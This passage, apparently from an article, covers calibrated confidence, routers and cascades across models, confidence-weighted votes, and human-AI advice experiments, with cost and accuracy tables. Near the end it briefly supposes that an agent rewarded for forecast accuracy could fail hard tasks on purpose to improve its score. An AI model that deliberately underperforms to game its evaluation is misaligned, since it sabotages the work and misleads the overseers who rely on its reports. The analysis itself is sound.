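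The practical gain is smaller than it seems because the budget counts only attempts, not the compute the model uses to state its confidence. The prompt allowed the model to reason before doing so, and GPT-OSS-20B may have partly solved some problems in the process. A user would also need a way to recognize the right answer among several attempts.

### Sending questions to different models

In a cascade, the simplest kind of router, a cheap model answers the questions it will probably get right and, instead of abstaining on the rest, passes them to a more expensive model. Lugoloobi and colleagues sent a problem from Qwen2.5-Math-7B to GPT-OSS-20B, at its medium reasoning setting, when the small model's probe gave less than a 60% chance of success. This was as accurate as using GPT-OSS-20B for every problem and cost 17% less. A cascade uses only the first model's estimates, so they don't need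 to be compared with another model's.

Their main experiment does compare models. It has five options, which are GPT-OSS-20B at three reasoning settings and two 7-billion-parameter models. Each option has its own probe, trained on that option's graded answers. For each problem, the router picks the option with the highest value of:

> estimated chance of success − λ · cost

Cost is the option's average cost on the training problems, rescaled from 0 to 1, and λ is the weight the user gives it. Every option answers five times, and its most common answer is taken as final. The costs below are in dollars at a commercial provider's prices. The router's row shows the cheapest setting listed in the paper that matches the best single option. "Perfect foresight" always picks the cheapest option that gets the problem right.

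| | MATH: accuracy | MATH: cost | GSM8K: accuracy | GSM8K: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 82.7% | 3.28 | 94.5% | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 91.4% | 18.43 | 88.4% | 1.39 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low | 86.6% | 4.00 | 90.0% | 0.39 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium | 91.4% | 11.78 | 93.3% | 0.82 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high | 92.0% | 40.00 | 94.4% | 2.14 |
| Random choice | 88.7% | 15.76 | 92.0% | 1.00 |
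| Router | 92.1% | 12.56 | 94.5% | 0.47 |
| Perfect foresight | 95.7% | 6.44 | 97.8% | 0.42 |

The paper's main result is that the router matched the high setting on MATH for about 70% less money. But using the medium setting for every problem would save about as much and score 0.6 percentage points lower than the high setting. Compared with that policy, the router gained 0.7 points for 7% more money. The router's benefit is clearer when λ is 0 and it ignores cost. It reached 93.1%, better than any single option, and still cost a third less than the high setting.

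On GSM8K, the router had nothing to add. Qwen2.5-Math-7B alone was as accurate and slightly cheaper, yet the router sent about half of the problems elsewhere. Perfect foresight would have reached 97.8%, so the models did succeed on different problems, but the probes couldn't find most of those differences. (Some of them are luck, which no forecast made before the attempt could capture.)

The router also matched the high setting on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, getting 28 right and costing about a third less. It saved money by sending 13 problems to the medium setting, but that is too few to conclude much. The high setting's probe did worse than guessing on these problems, so it can't have contributed much to the choice of setting.

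#### Why training on outcomes helps

The researchers trained each probe on one option's graded answers, then used separate problems to adjust its scores to match observed success rates. A score of 70% therefore means roughly the same chance of success for the small model as for GPT-OSS-20B, at least on similar problems. The percentages that models state themselves aren't comparable in this way, since one model may give 70% where another with the same chance of success gives 95%.

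The router can work without information that is private to each model. Suppose a small model solves 95% of easy problems and 30% of hard ones, and a large model solves 97% and 85%. A router that can tell easy problems from hard ones, and has both models' records, can send the easy problems to the small model and the hard ones to the large model. The near-zero results that Moran and Whiting found concern models of similar accuracy, whereas routers save money mainly by exploiting differences in accuracy and cost.

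### Comparing agents by their records

A manager without trained probes who gives a task to the more confident of two agents can choose the wrong one. Suppose the first agent predicts an 80% chance of success and the second predicts 60%. On similar tasks in the past, the first succeeded 35% of the time when it predicted 80%, and the second succeeded 70% of the time when it predicted 60%. The second agent should get the task because it succeeded more often when it made the same prediction in the past.

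The agents' estimates can still help decide who gets a task once they are corrected using each agent's record. If the first agent succeeds 85% of the time when it says 95%, and the second succeeds less often than that when it says 60%, the first should get the tasks on which they give those estimates.

Real models show the same problem. If the models were overconfident throughout, the results of Yang and colleagues imply that Qwen3-8B's average stated confidence on trivia questions was about 88% and GPT-OSS-20B's was about 82%. But GPT-OSS-20B was right more often (65% compared with 60%). On recent AIME problems, Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct stated similar average confidence, about 73% and 76%, but Qwen3-8B succeeded 21% of the time and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct 47%.

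A short record is enough to compare two agents if their success rates differ widely. With 20 past tasks for each agent at the relevant level, the gap between 35% and 70% has a standard error of about 15 percentage points, so a gap that large would rarely arise by chance. Detecting a gap of 10 points would require hundreds of tasks.

The record also has to come from similar work. Yang and colleagues recalibrated Qwen3-8B's stated confidence on AIME problems from 1983 to 2023 and tested it on problems from 2024 to 2026. Recalibration corrected most of the overconfidence but not all of it. The capability Brier score improved from 0.41 to 0.13, while always stating the model's actual average success rate on the new problems would have scored about 0.11.

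When a manager starts assigning work by record, the agent with the better record may get harder tasks, and its success rate will then fall even if it is as good as before. Assigning some tasks at random keeps the agents' records comparable.

### Votes weighted by confidence

When several models answer the same question, a system can give more weight to the confident ones. For a yes-or-no question where both answers are equally likely beforehand and the models make their mistakes independently, the correct way to combine the votes is to multiply the odds p / (1 − p) of the models on each side, where p is each model's probability of being right, and choose the side with the larger product.

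Suppose one model answers yes with 80% confidence and two others answer no with 60% confidence each. Multiplying the odds for each answer gives 4 for yes and 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 for no, so the probability of yes is 4 / (4 + 2.25) = 64%. If the first model is right only 35% of the time when it reports 80% confidence, and the other two are right 70% of the time when they report 60%, the same calculation gives yes a probability of 9%. Language models also tend to make the same mistakes, so agreement between two of them should count for less than it does in this calculation.

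Moran and Whiting's data suggest that weighting such votes by raw confidence would give the same overconfident models extra influence on nearly every question. Models that often said they could do a task on one benchmark tended to say so on others too (a typical correlation of about 0.5), and Google's Gemini models were consistently the most overconfident. This consistency also makes the bias easier to correct, because a model's past results on one kind of work give some indication of its bias on another.

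Confidence can be a better guide to competence when it is measured from a model's behavior instead of a number the model states. Lugoloobi and colleagues built a second router that picked the model whose five answers agreed most, after adjusting for cost. It reached 92.4% on MATH and 95.8% on GSM8K, compared with 92.0% and 94.5% for the best single options. The self-consistent model was therefore usually a good choice, even though the router wasn't trained on graded answers.

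The gains amount to only about 20 problems on each test. This router also costs $78 on MATH, compared with $40 for GPT-OSS-20B's high setting, because every model has to answer every problem five times before the router can choose. A plain vote over all 25 answers would cost the same, so comparing the router with that vote would be the natural test of whether the confidence adds anything.

### A less accurate adviser with better confidence

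When a person makes the final decision, the most accurate adviser isn't always the most helpful. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, analyze a person who can either keep their own answer or take the answer of an AI adviser that also states its confidence. An ideal decision-maker takes the adviser's answer when its confidence is above a switch point, where the adviser is exactly as likely to be right as the person. If the person is right with probability h on every question, then:

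> joint accuracy = h · P(confidence below switch point) + P(confidence above switch point and adviser right)

Suppose the person and the adviser are each right 55% of the time, and the adviser's confidence perfectly separates its right answers from its wrong ones. The person accepts the 55% of the adviser's answers that are right and uses their own judgment on the other 45%, for an accuracy of 55% + 45% × 55%, or about 80%. An adviser that is right 66% of the time but always equally confident is less useful, because the best the person can do is follow it every time and be right 66% of the time.

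Li and Steyvers tested this with 110 people, each paired with one of five advisers whose accuracy and AUROC the researchers had set. On each trial, the person watched a three-second animation of colored dots and judged which of four colors was the most common. They then saw the adviser's answer and confidence, could change their own answer, and learned the correct one. The "ideal" column shows the result of their formula for someone with a 55% chance of being right on each trial, which is close to the participants' average.

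| Adviser's accuracy | Adviser's AUROC | Ideal | People before advice | People after advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 66% | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 71% | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 76% | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 82% | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 77% | 57% | 78% |

People with the 55%-accurate adviser did significantly better than people with any of the first three advisers, even though all three were right more often. They did as well as people whose adviser had the same AUROC but higher accuracy.

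The result holds only when the adviser's confidence is unusually informative. According to the same formula, a 55%-accurate adviser needs an AUROC of about 0.80 just to match a 66%-accurate adviser whose confidence is uninformative. Many of the stated estimates in earlier experiments had a lower AUROC than that. Participants also learned the correct answer after every trial, so they could work out how far to trust the adviser's confidence, as the manager did with the track record.

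The advantage also depends on what the person can contribute. Someone who is only guessing should always follow the adviser, so only the adviser's accuracy matters. The formula assumes that the person is as accurate on the questions the adviser gets wrong as on the others, which is usually untrue when both are language models. Models X and Y, for example, were each right on 60 of 100 questions, but Y was right on only 10 of the 40 that X missed. If X's confidence identified all its errors and Y answered those questions instead, the pair would get 70 right, compared with 84 if their errors were independent.

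### Forecasts of a shared result

Once several agents work together, a forecast of success may concern the team's result instead of the forecaster's own. Suppose a worker does all of a team's tasks while an observer does nothing. Both can see whether a task is easy, in which case the team succeeds 90% of the time, or hard, in which case it succeeds 10% of the time. Both state exactly these chances. On an easy task, the expected Brier score of each is:

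> 0.9 · (0.9 − 1)² + 0.1 · (0.9 − 0)² = 0.09

The expected Brier score is also 0.09 on a hard task. If half of the tasks are easy, the worker and the observer both have perfect calibration, an AUROC of 0.90 and a 64% gain over the base rate. Their forecasts are identical, so they get the same result on every score. An observer who could also see test results that the worker couldn't would score better than the worker.

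A manager who kept the better forecaster might therefore dismiss the only agent that did any work. Rewarding the worker for accurate forecasts would not help either, since it could improve its score by failing hard tasks on purpose. To find out who contributes, the manager has to run similar tasks with and without each agent and compare how often the team succeeds. The success rate would stay at 50% without the observer and fall to zero without the worker.
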